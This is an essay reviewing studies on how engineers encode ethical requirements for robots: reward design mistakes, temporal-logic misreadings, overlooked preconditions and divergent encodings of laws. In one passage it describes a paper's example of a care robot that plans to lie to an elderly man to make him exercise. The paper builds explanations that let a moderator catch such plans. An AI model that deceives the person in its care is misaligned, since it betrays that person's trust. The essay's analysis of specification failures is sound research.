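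A better-designed reward could have met the requirement from every starting point. For example, the expert could set a low penalty for violations only on the roads that lead into the office, since every trip ends on exactly one of them. But like the road-by-road penalties in the previous section, this would often save less time than the constraint.

The gap between the two methods is therefore partly due to the mathematics. It shows that the ethical context is a better tool for this kind of requirement, but it is a poor measure of how well the experts understood the requirement, which was the same in both tasks.

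### How much seven answers can show

All seven experts succeeded with the ethical context, but a sample of seven can easily fail to reveal a common mistake. If one in three such experts would get the task wrong, seven chosen at random would still all get it right about 6% of the time. Svegliato and colleagues plotted a policy for each task and location in the city, but the extra policies add little evidence. All the policies that one expert produced with one method depend on the same few numbers, so there are only seven independent answers per method.

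The paper reports no significance test. One might have been worthwhile even with this sample, since if the two methods were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that all seven experts did better with the same one. But Svegliato and colleagues describe the results by policy, not by person, so readers can't tell whether that happened. They also don't give any spread for the times. Two experts who each got stuck on the reward for an extra hour and a quarter would be enough to produce the whole difference in the averages. Randomizing the order of the tasks was sensible, because what an expert learned about the city in the first task would help in the second, but seven people can't be split equally between two orders.

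The choice of requirement matters more than any of this. Svegliato and colleagues designed the method, wrote the software and chose the test. They asked the experts to cap the expected number of violations, which is the kind of limit their framework for duties takes as input. If they had asked for an absolute ban, which a large enough penalty can also enforce, the experts would probably have done well with both methods. I expect the ethical context would still have an advantage across a fair mixture of requirements, but a smaller one. Nobody has tested it on such a mixture, or outside driving.

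The experiment also had no participants with ethical training, so it can't show whether such training would have made a difference. It probably wouldn't have on this task. An ethicist who had never seen an MDP would have found the task much harder than the seven engineers did.

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published by late 2026. When Nashed and colleagues extended the method to systems that model other people, they tested it only in simulation, although they regard human error in design as a major source of ethical risk and want better tools for designers. Later work on moral rules for planners has mostly addressed other questions. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for how well artificial agents follow moral norms in order of priority, rather than how well people write them. Zhong and colleagues offer Principles2Plan to domain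 experts and robotics researchers, but acknowledge that the rules it generates might add to a user's work.

*Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, a study outside ethics, comes closer in form. It asked people to program a simulated household robot, in some conditions by setting goals for an MDP. But it too spelled out every task for the participants, including the priorities. In one task, the robot had to stay in the kitchen and avoid a person, and the instructions gave priority to avoiding the person.

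### How experts fare with rewards that have no ethical content

Experts make mistakes like those in the 2021 reward functions even when the task involves no ethics, so the 2021 mistakes may not be due to a lack of ethical training. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported on 30 people, mostly graduate students, who had experience of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error.

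The participants had an hour to train an agent that moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it became thirsty with probability 0.1. Its goal was to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A good answer is 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is, whether or not it is thirsty.

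Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour, but in opposite corners only 47% did. One participant gave these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The agent adds up its reward over time, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat, even though the reward seems reasonable as a ranking of how good each situation is. The agent can collect 0.3 at nearly every step by staying at the water, whereas walking to the food risks −1 for every step on which it is both hungry and thirsty. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps away, and the agent becomes thirsty on the way about six times in ten. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants ranked situations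 by how good each one is, while only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

An engineer could make the same mistake with an ethical requirement. Suppose the medicine robot from the first section loses 1 point on every step but gets 2 points for each step on which it waits politely outside the patient's door. Waiting then earns a net point per step, so the robot will stand in the corridor indefinitely, holding the medicine, even though the engineer was right that waiting is polite.

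This part of the study applies well to planning, because Booth and colleagues checked each reward by computing its best policy, as a planner would. They also found that, of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard learning algorithm. That finding applies less well, because a planner that solves its model exactly doesn't have this problem.

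Experts can do better when they get help checking their designs. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards for a simulated car that merges into the leftmost lane. Each reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as speed, distance from other vehicles and steering effort. After each design, the expert saw a new traffic scene and revised the weights. The program chose this scene in one of three ways: at random, by how crowded it was, or by how much the expert's next revision was likely to reveal about the driving they wanted.

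He and Dragan then counted violations of seven rules, including collisions and driving off the track, in scenes that the experts had not used. The third way of choosing scenes led to the fewest violations. In some of the most useful scenes, the car broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision, and the experts could see that they didn't want it to drive like that. Nobody had given them a requirement to encode, so they were partly finding out what they wanted. The seven experts in the 2021 experiment had no reason to do this, because their instructions defined what counted as a violation.

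A more recent experiment is closer to the job of encoding somebody else's judgement. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, recruited 11 practitioners of reinforcement learning with master's degrees or doctorates. They had to set eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander so that it matched the preferences of a domain expert, who had watched pairs of landings and picked the better one in each. All of them could see the total reward that their weights gave to each landing. Six also saw a score for overall agreement with the expert:

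score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) · (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the reward's ranking and the expert's, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's. If 12 of 15 pairs have the same order and there are no ties, the score is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6.

Landers trained with rewards from the group that saw the score touched down on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The groups were very small and the averages uncertain, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points, but the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042). Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. Those without the score had enough information to compare their reward with the expert's choices, pair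 by pair, but most of their landers still missed the pad. This suggests that giving engineers a clear record of what someone else wants is not enough for them to write a reward that reflects it.

### Rewards that engineers wrote for their own cars

In most of these studies, someone other than the engineers decided what the system should do, but *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when engineers decide for themselves. It collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher total.

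Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward function would accept. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward for a trip. For example, suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 20 for a crash. A successful trip is worth 10 points, a crash halfway is worth 5 − 20 = −15, and staying parked is worth 0. The equation gives p = 0.6, or three successful trips for every two crashes. That is one crash every 20 kilometres. An engineer who looks only at the numbers 1 and 20 could easily think that this car puts safety first.

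A car could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States, based on a rough estimate of their crash rate, and still be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine reward functions.

There are some excuses for these numbers. One of the nine came from work on a racing video game. A mild crash penalty can also help early in training, when a heavy one may teach the car not to move at all. Research prototypes don't carry passengers, and their developers may never have meant these numbers for the road. But each team still made an ethical decision about how many crashes a faster journey is worth, probably in most cases without working out what it had decided. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

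Most of these results no longer describe how people write rewards. Language models can now propose a reward, train a policy with it, and revise it based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems and reports that their rewards typically far surpass those that people write. But a high score doesn't guarantee acceptable behaviour. In one simulated care task, a robot that scratches a patient's itch scored well on the task's standard reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The standard reward came with the benchmark, so the fault was already in what people had chosen to measure.

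### From encoding a requirement to specifying ethics

Svegliato and colleagues describe the experts' two tasks as ones that "implemented an ethically compliant self-driving vehicle". Somebody who reads this and then sees the perfect results could easily reason as follows:

1. The experts correctly encoded an ethical requirement that somebody had stated for them.
2. Specifying ethics for a robot consists of encoding stated requirements.
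3. Therefore, the experts can specify ethics for a robot.

The first premise is true of the ethical context, and the evidence for it is decent, though it comes from seven people and one requirement. The premise is mostly false of the reward, and Booth and colleagues' results suggest that the same would hold for many experts and many requirements, ethical or not. Engineers can therefore encode a stated requirement if they have a suitable tool.

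The experiment did not test the second premise at all. By the time the experts began, Svegliato and colleagues had already done the choosing and the interpreting. To see how much work that was, suppose the residents of the city had asked only that the cars "drive considerately around pedestrians". To get from there to the requirement in the experiment, somebody has to make at least these decisions:

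- **What to regulate.** The requirement covers speed but not, for example, how much room the car leaves or whether it stops for people who are waiting to cross.
- **How many violations to allow.** One per trip sounds strict, but a car that makes two trips a day may then commit 730 violations a year.
- **Whether the limit applies to every trip or only on average.** In the three-road example from the previous section, a car that kept to an average of one still committed two or three violations on about a quarter of its trips.
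- **How to compare violations.** High speed on a nearly empty road counts the same as normal speed among many pedestrians.
- **Who bears the risk.** If the planner uses the whole allowance on the one city street along a route, the people who live there are exposed to a violation on every trip, and everybody else to none.

An expert could get a perfect score without making any ethical judgement. An expert who decided that one violation per trip was too many, and so entered a lower tolerance, would have scored worse. Rewarding participants for carrying out the instruction was reasonable given the experiment's purpose, but it meant that ethical judgement could only lower their scores.

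A defender of the method could drop the second premise and argue that ethicists or the public can state the ethical requirements, leaving engineers only to encode them. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had already described a method that keeps an ethical term separate from the rest of the reward so that designers would not "need to be well-versed in ethical decision-making".

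I think this is the best case for the method, and the 2021 results support it within their limits. But the engineer needs a requirement stated as exactly as the one in the experiment. A member of the public would say "at most once" and leave out "in expectation". An engineer who then enters a tolerance of 1 has decided, perhaps without noticing, that an average will do.

Svegliato and colleagues, who let developers choose the requirements, don't claim otherwise. Nashed and colleagues say more directly that the method solves "a small part of this pipeline", and that the rest includes finding out who has a stake in the system and what they value. They doubt that surveys of online workers could provide this information, because the answers wouldn't be specific enough to the application, and they recommend meetings with the people affected.

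A test of the second premise would give engineers the residents' sentence instead of the finished requirement. Each engineer would write an exact requirement and then encode it, and a second group with ethical training would do the same with a programmer's help. The researchers could then check separately whether each car obeyed the requirement written for it and whether the residents, after seeing the car drive, accepted that requirement as what they had meant. If every car obeyed its requirement but the residents rejected half of the requirements, better encoding software would not help.

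## Whether people can tell what a formal requirement allows

Residents can judge a requirement by watching a car drive. Before the robot is running, somebody has to check the requirement by working out what the formal model permits. This check is necessary even when the requirement is encoded correctly.

The privacy condition for the medicine robot in the first section was

G (inside → invited)

The formula is faithful if the nursing home wants the robot never to be inside uninvited. On Monday afternoon the robot knocks, the patient calls "come in", and the robot delivers the medicine and leaves. At three the next morning it comes back with another dose and walks in while the patient is asleep. The formula is true throughout, because "invited" became true on Monday and no action in the model makes it false again. The PDDL precondition (invited ?r ?d) also allows the second visit.

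Adding one line, the effect `(not (invited ?r ?d))`, to the action for leaving the room fixes the problem, but noticing that the line is missing is harder. People take it for granted that an invitation lapses when the visitor goes home, so they easily forget to write it down. Software can confirm that the night visit satisfies the formula, but only a person who knows what the nursing home meant can recognize that the visit is unwanted, and that person has to think of the visit first.

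### Describing a formula and writing one

Checking a formula requires understanding its notation, and even specialists have some trouble with it. The work in *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a research talk on robot planning, in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of the subject, noticed. The team then tested students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had met temporal logic before. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues) reports a later, similar test of 24 people, most of them at a specialist symposium on temporal logic in AI. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

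| | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Symposium, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 20% |
| Writing a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 34% |

The 2021 tests used questions that earlier students had got wrong, so these rates probably overstate how often such people would make mistakes with an ordinary requirement. The symposium participants answered different questions, some about a less familiar variant of the logic. But in all three groups, writing was harder than reading.

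The most common writing error in the 2022 study was to leave out "always". For the medicine robot, this would give

inside → invited

which applies only to the first moment. The robot starts in the corridor, so "inside" is false and the formula is true, whatever the robot does afterwards. A planner would send it straight in and report no problem.

To check a formula, people have to know the notation and also search through everything the robot could do while obeying it. An engineer can describe G (inside → invited) perfectly and never think of the night visit, so the lower error rates for reading don't show that checking is easy.

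### Judging every plan that obeys a specification

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people carry out this search. STL stands for signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to the usual operators. Most of the 62 participants were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also recruited from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify systems and prove things about them.

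Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue agent wins if it fetches a flag and brings it home while avoiding any red agents, which never move. Each case had a starting position and a specification that limited the agent's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could obey it. In an invented example, the specification requires the agent to avoid red agents throughout and reach the flag within 20 steps. This doesn't guarantee a win, because the agent could obey it by reaching the flag and staying there.

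Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a win was guaranteed would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to approve whatever they saw, so they were usually right when a specification guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it permitted a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For a care robot, this error is more dangerous than rejecting a sound requirement, because the person approves a requirement that permits harm.

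The notation can't explain much of this. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but neither the format nor the length of the specifications, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made a significant difference to their accuracy.

Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods. Siu and colleagues don't report their accuracy separately, but familiarity correlated only weakly with score across all participants (0.28). According to MIT News (2023), people with training did only slightly better than novices. The 13 familiar participants were much more confident than the other 49, but about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. With only 13 people in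 the familiar group, the study could have missed a similarly small difference among them. Even so, a manager would have learned very little from an expert's confidence in a specification.

In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people by having them work through examples. In a similar game, 55 participants judged whether a specification guaranteed a win. One group just answered, while the other two had to draw paths first. They needed three paths that obeyed the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost before they could answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

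Average accuracy was 65%, but there were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would have given 50%. The researchers also left out eight people who had given up, which probably raised the average. The groups that drew paths spent about twice as long on the task and scored 66% and 67%, compared with 62% for the group that didn't, but the differences were not significant. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either.

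The paths participants drew show one reason why the extra work didn't help. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification they were meant to obey. When a specification permitted losses, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than those who correctly rejected it. A specification that permits losses can also permit many wins, so a participant could draw three valid winning paths and conclude that every path wins. An engineer could make the same mistake by testing G (inside → invited) on three imagined polite visits.

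One participant found a better method: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." An engineer could check the medicine robot's rules the same way, by imagining a machine built to intrude as often as they allow. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases. They also wonder whether lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than specialists in logic. No experiment seems to have tested this by late 2026, or to have repeated the game with better tools. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, still warns that a formally valid plan can miss what the user meant by safety.

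### Conditions that nobody wrote down

The night visit is possible because a condition is missing. *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (Liang, Pellier and colleagues, 2018) describes a small experiment with a real robot that shows how easily people overlook a missing condition. The 11 participants were mostly new to planning, although three had attended a related course. Each guided the arm of a Baxter robot to move a red block from zone D to zone A. The demonstration gave the robot an action model with the precondition "red block on zone D" and the effect "red block on zone A".

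All 11 participants understood the model, but when the researchers asked for improvements, nobody pointed out that it should work for blocks of any colour or that zone A had to be empty. The researchers then showed the robot failing, first with a blue block and later with a block already on zone A. Everyone then saw what was wrong, but most had trouble wording the second condition. They proposed rules like "do not place the object on zone A, if it is occupied", which an engineer would still have to turn into the precondition "zone A is empty".

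The colour problem was explicit in the model, which contained the word "red", so the experiment doesn't prove that omissions are harder to see than errors. Neither fault was apparent to the participants, because the model was correct for the only situation they had seen.

There are still good reasons to expect omissions to be harder to spot than wrong conditions. A reader can check each written condition and question the word "red", for example. To find a missing condition, the reader has to think of a situation in which its absence matters. Readers also fill in the missing condition themselves without noticing. Almost half of Liang and colleagues' participants expected Baxter to take account of the occupied zone, although nothing in its model mentioned one.

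People sometimes assume that a formula requires more than it does. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online tutor whose roughly 254 users had given 2,261 answers, 23% of them wrong. The most common misconception was to assume an "always" that the formula didn't contain, and the next was to expect formulas to be stronger than they are. Novices also write formulas that leave out necessary constraints. In *Right or Wrong* (2024), about 15% of their submissions in temporal logic and first-order logic were too permissive, compared with about 7% in two simpler logics.

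People can overlook excessive restrictions too. In *Assessing user specifications for robot task planning*, Blidaru, Smith and Kulić had eight students mark no-go zones and one-way or two-way roads on a map for a warehouse robot. One student cut the robot off from one of its destinations and didn't notice. Those whose rules lengthened the robot's routes most rated their own work 8.8 on average, while the three whose rules lengthened them least rated theirs 7.3. The planner at least fails to find a plan when a requirement blocks the task, but it gives no such warning when a requirement is too permissive.

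Engineers can guard against some omissions by following a fixed rule. If a patient asks the robot to leave, a formula that requires it to leave "eventually", with no time limit, lets it stay until the evening. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots that handle objects, avoids this problem by giving every "eventually" a five-second time limit. A rule like this works because a missing deadline is a known type of fault that looks the same in every formula. But an engineer can't learn from a checklist about temporal logic that an invitation lapses when the visitor leaves.

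To tell what a formal requirement allows, engineers may need to see cases they wouldn't have thought of. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates example behaviours for a formula about driving. The tool helped even the researchers, who had backgrounds in logic, find where the formulas they had written differed from what they meant. The scenes that He and Dragan chose for their reward designers worked in much the same way.

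### Asking why the robot chose one plan over another

A person can also question the robot's plan. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for this, built around models like those in PDDL. An engineer gives every action and fact a number, which is negative if it is morally bad, zero if it is neutral and positive if it is good. The software can then restrict the model so that every plan satisfies one of three ethical principles.

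For deontology, which here means only that a plan contains no inherently bad action, the software deletes the bad actions. For utilitarianism, it looks for the reachable final state with the highest total utility and makes that state the goal. If that state doesn't include the robot's original goal, no plan for the task is permissible. The do-no-harm principle rules out causing a bad outcome. For each bad fact, the software adds a marker that becomes true when an action produces the fact and false when an action removes it. A plan may not end with a bad fact and its marker both true.

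The last principle has a gap like the one in the invitation formula. It counts a bad fact as harm only if the fact is true when the plan ends. That is enough for a death, which is permanent, but it misses any harm that is over by then. Suppose an engineer marks "inside without an invitation" as bad. If the medicine robot enters uninvited, hands over the medicine and goes back to the corridor, it has done no harm according to the principle, because it is no longer inside when the plan ends.

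*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives an example of what a user can ask. A care robot is trying to get an elderly man called Frank to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that it will be decommissioned if he doesn't stay healthy. The robot plans to lie, and a moderator asks why it doesn't beg. The software changes the model so that the plan must include begging, computes a new plan and judges both plans by the principle the moderator has chosen. Under deontology, its explanation is that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, while the new plan is permissible because begging him is not bad. The 2022 version also handles suggestions that break the principle, by computing the plan without the principle and explaining what is wrong with that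 plan.

For the 2022 user study, the researchers recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245. Each person read a robot's judgement of the trolley problem, in which a man can pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The judgement came with an explanation based on one of the three principles. Half of the explanations covered only pulling the lever, and the other half also covered doing nothing. Participants then predicted how the same robot would judge a second case, in which the man can save the five only by pushing somebody off a bridge.

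Their predictions depended on the principle in the robot's explanation. People who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing than did people who had read either of the other explanations. The utilitarian and deontological robots had both said that pulling the lever was permissible, so the difference between those two groups must have come from the reasons the robots gave. The longer explanations seemed to help slightly, but not significantly.

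This is good evidence that people can learn from a sentence or two which principle a robot follows, but weaker evidence that they know what the robot will do. In the deontological explanation, participants read only that "pulling a lever is not inherently bad". Participants who predicted that this robot would refuse to push a man off a bridge had to assume that it counted that action as inherently bad. Most people would, but the robot does so only if an engineer has given the action a negative number. If the engineer forgot, the prediction would be wrong, and participants could not have known this from the explanation.

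A question about the right action, however, would expose the mistake. Somebody who asked why the robot doesn't push the man would get the answer that pushing him is permissible because it is not inherently bad. Anyone can see that this is wrong without knowing logic. I think the most useful feature of such explanations is that they can turn an omission into a false statement that people can read. The user study didn't test this, since the participants read finished explanations and didn't ask their own questions. The user must also think of the action to ask about, which is again the hard part.

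### From capture the flag to an ethical requirement

Among these studies, only the work by Krarup and colleagues had any ethical content. Engineers at work should in some ways do better than the participants. They know their own robot, can run simulations, and have more time than people in the 2024 game, who took about two minutes per specification when they didn't have to draw paths. G (inside → invited) is also much shorter than any specification in either game.

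But in capture the flag, the participants knew exactly what counted as winning. Liang and colleagues' participants didn't need to be told that a robot shouldn't put one block on top of another. After the night visit, the robot's log shows a successful delivery, and an engineer could read it without seeing anything wrong. Even an engineer who thinks of the visit has to know whether this patient would mind it. Hurley and colleagues expected people to do worse when the aim is less exact than winning a game, and I expect the same for ethical requirements.

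The words in an ethical requirement might make it harder to tell what the requirement allows. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others in which computer scientists trained in the specification language Z fell back on everyday assumptions when a specification referred to things in the real world. A formula about privacy or consent is full of words that refer to such things. If the engineer had called the fact p instead of "invited", a reader might well have asked when p becomes false.

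Some researchers want to spare users the formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels example sequences of events as acceptable or not, and the software discards every candidate formula that conflicts with a label. A nurse or a patient could do this without training in logic, though the method has not yet been tested with human users. The examples can contain only the facts that the engineer put into the model. If those are "inside" and "invited", the night visit looks the same as one at three in the afternoon, and the patient may well label it acceptable.

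## Turning an ethical principle into an exact condition

An engineer who chooses which facts to include in a robot's model is interpreting the principle that the robot is meant to follow. People who agree on a principle can still disagree about what the robot should do, because the principle leaves open how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

### What "do not endanger pedestrians" leaves open

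In *Coding ethics*, Grossman (2022) describes a workshop in which participants had to redesign a fictional city's delivery robots. Injuries to pedestrians had risen since the robots arrived, and residents of a retirement community complained that the robots interfered with their daily walks. One obvious remedy was to limit the robots to human walking speed, but Grossman notes that somebody then has to specify that speed precisely. A healthy adult walks at about 1.4 metres per second, but many people in their eighties walk at less than 1. A robot travelling at 1.4 metres per second will overtake nearly everybody in the retirement community.

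Suppose the city agrees that its robots must not endanger pedestrians. An engineer still has to define danger. A robot travelling at 1.4 metres per second passes 30 centimetres from a woman with a walking frame. It doesn't touch her, but she is startled, steps back off the kerb and breaks her wrist. If danger means contact, or being on course for a collision, the robot followed the rule, because it was always going to miss her. If danger means coming within 45 centimetres of a person, the robot broke the rule, but so does every robot that squeezes past a crowded bus stop.

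A robot poses some risk whenever it leaves its depot, so the engineer needs to set a threshold and the period it covers. If the robots are allowed a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody each time they pass a person, 200 robots that each pass 500 people a day will injure somebody every ten days on average. In a city of 750,000 people, the average resident's risk is about 1 in 20,000 per year. For a resident of the retirement community who meets a robot 20 times a day, it is about 1 in 140. The engineer could instead cap each person's yearly risk, but this might keep all robots off the retirement community's street, including those that deliver its residents' shopping.

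Even a rule that seems safe, such as stopping whenever in doubt, needs exceptions, because a robot that stops on a narrow pavement can force a wheelchair user into the road. If a robot always gives way, teenagers can also block it for fun, which matters more when it is carrying someone's insulin.

The robot's sensors add another decision. Suppose the camera reports only that the shape ahead is a person with probability p, and that the robot will hit whatever is there unless it stops. If H is the harm of hitting a person and C is the harm of stopping for nothing, stopping has the lower expected harm when

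p · H > (1 − p) · C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + H)

If hitting a person is 99 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop whenever p is above 1%. If it is 9,999 times as bad, the limit is 0.01%, and the robot will stop for many shadows and bin bags. An engineer who sets the limit at 50%, which looks neutral, has made H equal to C and so treated injuring a pedestrian as no worse than a short delay.

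Some of these questions have technical answers. For example, the engineer can measure how far the robot travels before it stops. But no measurement can determine how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one injury, and each answer leaves different people worse off.

The engineer also needs a default for situations the rules don't cover. In another exercise at the same workshop, groups wrote rules about which objects a household robot could bring to whom, such as no beer for the baby. Grossman reports that some groups listed what was forbidden and others listed what was permitted. If somebody asks for a kitchen knife and the list doesn't mention knives, the robot brings it if the list is of forbidden objects and refuses if the list is of permitted ones. Grossman's own group couldn't agree on who in the house should have authority over the robot until somebody asked who was paying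 for it.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Programmers can implement the same rule very differently even when it already contains a number. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti showed this in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, an experiment they presented in 2013. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability*, 52 programmers with no legal training worked separately from the same record of a car's speed during an hour-long commute. Each wrote a program that compared the speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from zero tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

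According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The speeds came from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer, and the researchers compiled realistic speed limits by hand. One group had to implement "the letter of the law". For another group, the researchers wrote a detailed specification, had a computer scientist and an attorney check it, and explained it aloud.

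A few invented readings show how reasonable programs can differ this much. The limit is 30 miles per hour, and the sensor records one speed per second:

30, 31, 32, 31, 30, 31, 36, 37, 31, 30

| The program issues a ticket for | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above the limit | 7 |
| Every unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Every unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Every unbroken stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

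A sensor that took two readings per second would roughly double the first figure and leave the others about the same, so under the first program the driver's fine depends on the hardware. Shay and colleagues mention this problem. The programmers had to decide whether consecutive readings above the limit were one offence or many, and whether the length of the offence should matter. They also found that hills pushed the car over the speed limit when its cruise control was set to exactly that speed, so a program with no tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to obey the law.

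Some of the students who had implemented the letter of the law noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The programmers told the researchers they would not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). One would have agreed if she could secretly exempt herself. These answers could simply reflect a dislike of speed cameras, but we would also expect them from people who had encoded a rule without asking whether it was fair.

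The programmers had different instructions, so the range from none to one per reading probably overstates how much people diverge when given the same instructions. But even those with the most literal instructions had to decide how many offences a string of readings contained.

### Where the comparison with law breaks down

A speed limit should be much easier to interpret than an ethical principle such as "respect the patient's privacy". The speed limit has an official wording and an exact threshold, and a court can settle doubts about its meaning, but nobody has the same authority over the meaning of the principle.

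People also soften legal rules when they enforce them. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that lawmakers assumed some leniency and discretion when they wrote the laws that machines now enforce. Red-light cameras often allow a "grace period" of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which replaces a police officer's judgement with a number that somebody had to choose. A robot's ethical requirement has to replace even more judgement, because a nurse decides at every door whether it is a good moment to go in.

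In other ways, the experiment makes interpretation look harder than it is for a robot. A ticketing program judges what somebody else has already done, and it can treat people unfairly by being too strict or too lenient. A planner decides what its own robot will do next, so it can leave a margin for error. A car that never exceeds 25 miles per hour would get no ticket from any of the four programs in the table, so its engineer doesn't have to know which program is right.

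A margin works for speed because slower is safer under every interpretation. It works less well for pedestrians, since a stationary robot may block a wheelchair user. It can fail completely for privacy, as with the two nursing-home residents who disagreed about whether a robot should come in after knocking or wait for permission.

Disagreement over how to interpret a rule is also a more serious problem in law than in robot requirements. Two drivers who do the same thing on the same road should get the same ticket. Two nursing homes, though, can reasonably want different rules about bedroom doors, so two engineers may interpret privacy differently without either being wrong. The test of each interpretation is whether the people who live with the robot would accept the result.

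### How far legally trained coders agree

The West Point students knew little law, so perhaps people with the right training would have agreed. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) tested this with only three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on encoding Australian law. In the first week, each separately encoded four copyright exceptions (research, criticism, parody and news reporting) in a logic for obligations, permissions and exceptions. They had up to seven and a half hours. The average similarity between their encodings was 4.27%.

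The second week began with a two-hour meeting at which the three agreed on key terms. They then separately encoded three other sections of the same act, and the similarity rose to 57.64%.

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because two rules can share no terms and still mean the same thing. For the medicine robot, one engineer might write "inside → invited" and another "entered → consentGiven". Much of the improvement in the second week probably came from using the same names.

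The second figure is harder to dismiss because the coders' rules still differed a good deal even though they were using an agreed vocabulary. Witt and colleagues found that participants continued to interpret the text differently, partly because of vague words, ambiguous syntax and overlaps between sections. Reviewing definitions and case law could resolve many of these differences, but not all. For instance, no one can know the facts of a future case in advance.

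The improvement is probably real, but the exact percentages don't deserve much weight. The coders had a week of practice by the time of the second test, the sections were different, and every group had the meeting. In *ICAIL 2021*, a blog post on an earlier version of the study, Gauntlet173 reports that the rules were 16% similar in the first week and 38% similar in the second, after some data cleaning. Gauntlet173 also notes that the researchers had no standard way to measure similarity, so the size of the improvement depends on the measure used.

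Similar encodings can also all be wrong, since three coders can share a misreading. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026), a team that encoded French family benefits matched the official simulator and found a rule that another program had left out. Comparing outputs alone revealed that omission, but uncovering the "micro-choices" of interpretation in housing benefits took legal analysis and interviews. If two programs rest on the same choice, they give the same answer, so comparing their outputs doesn't reveal that a choice was made.

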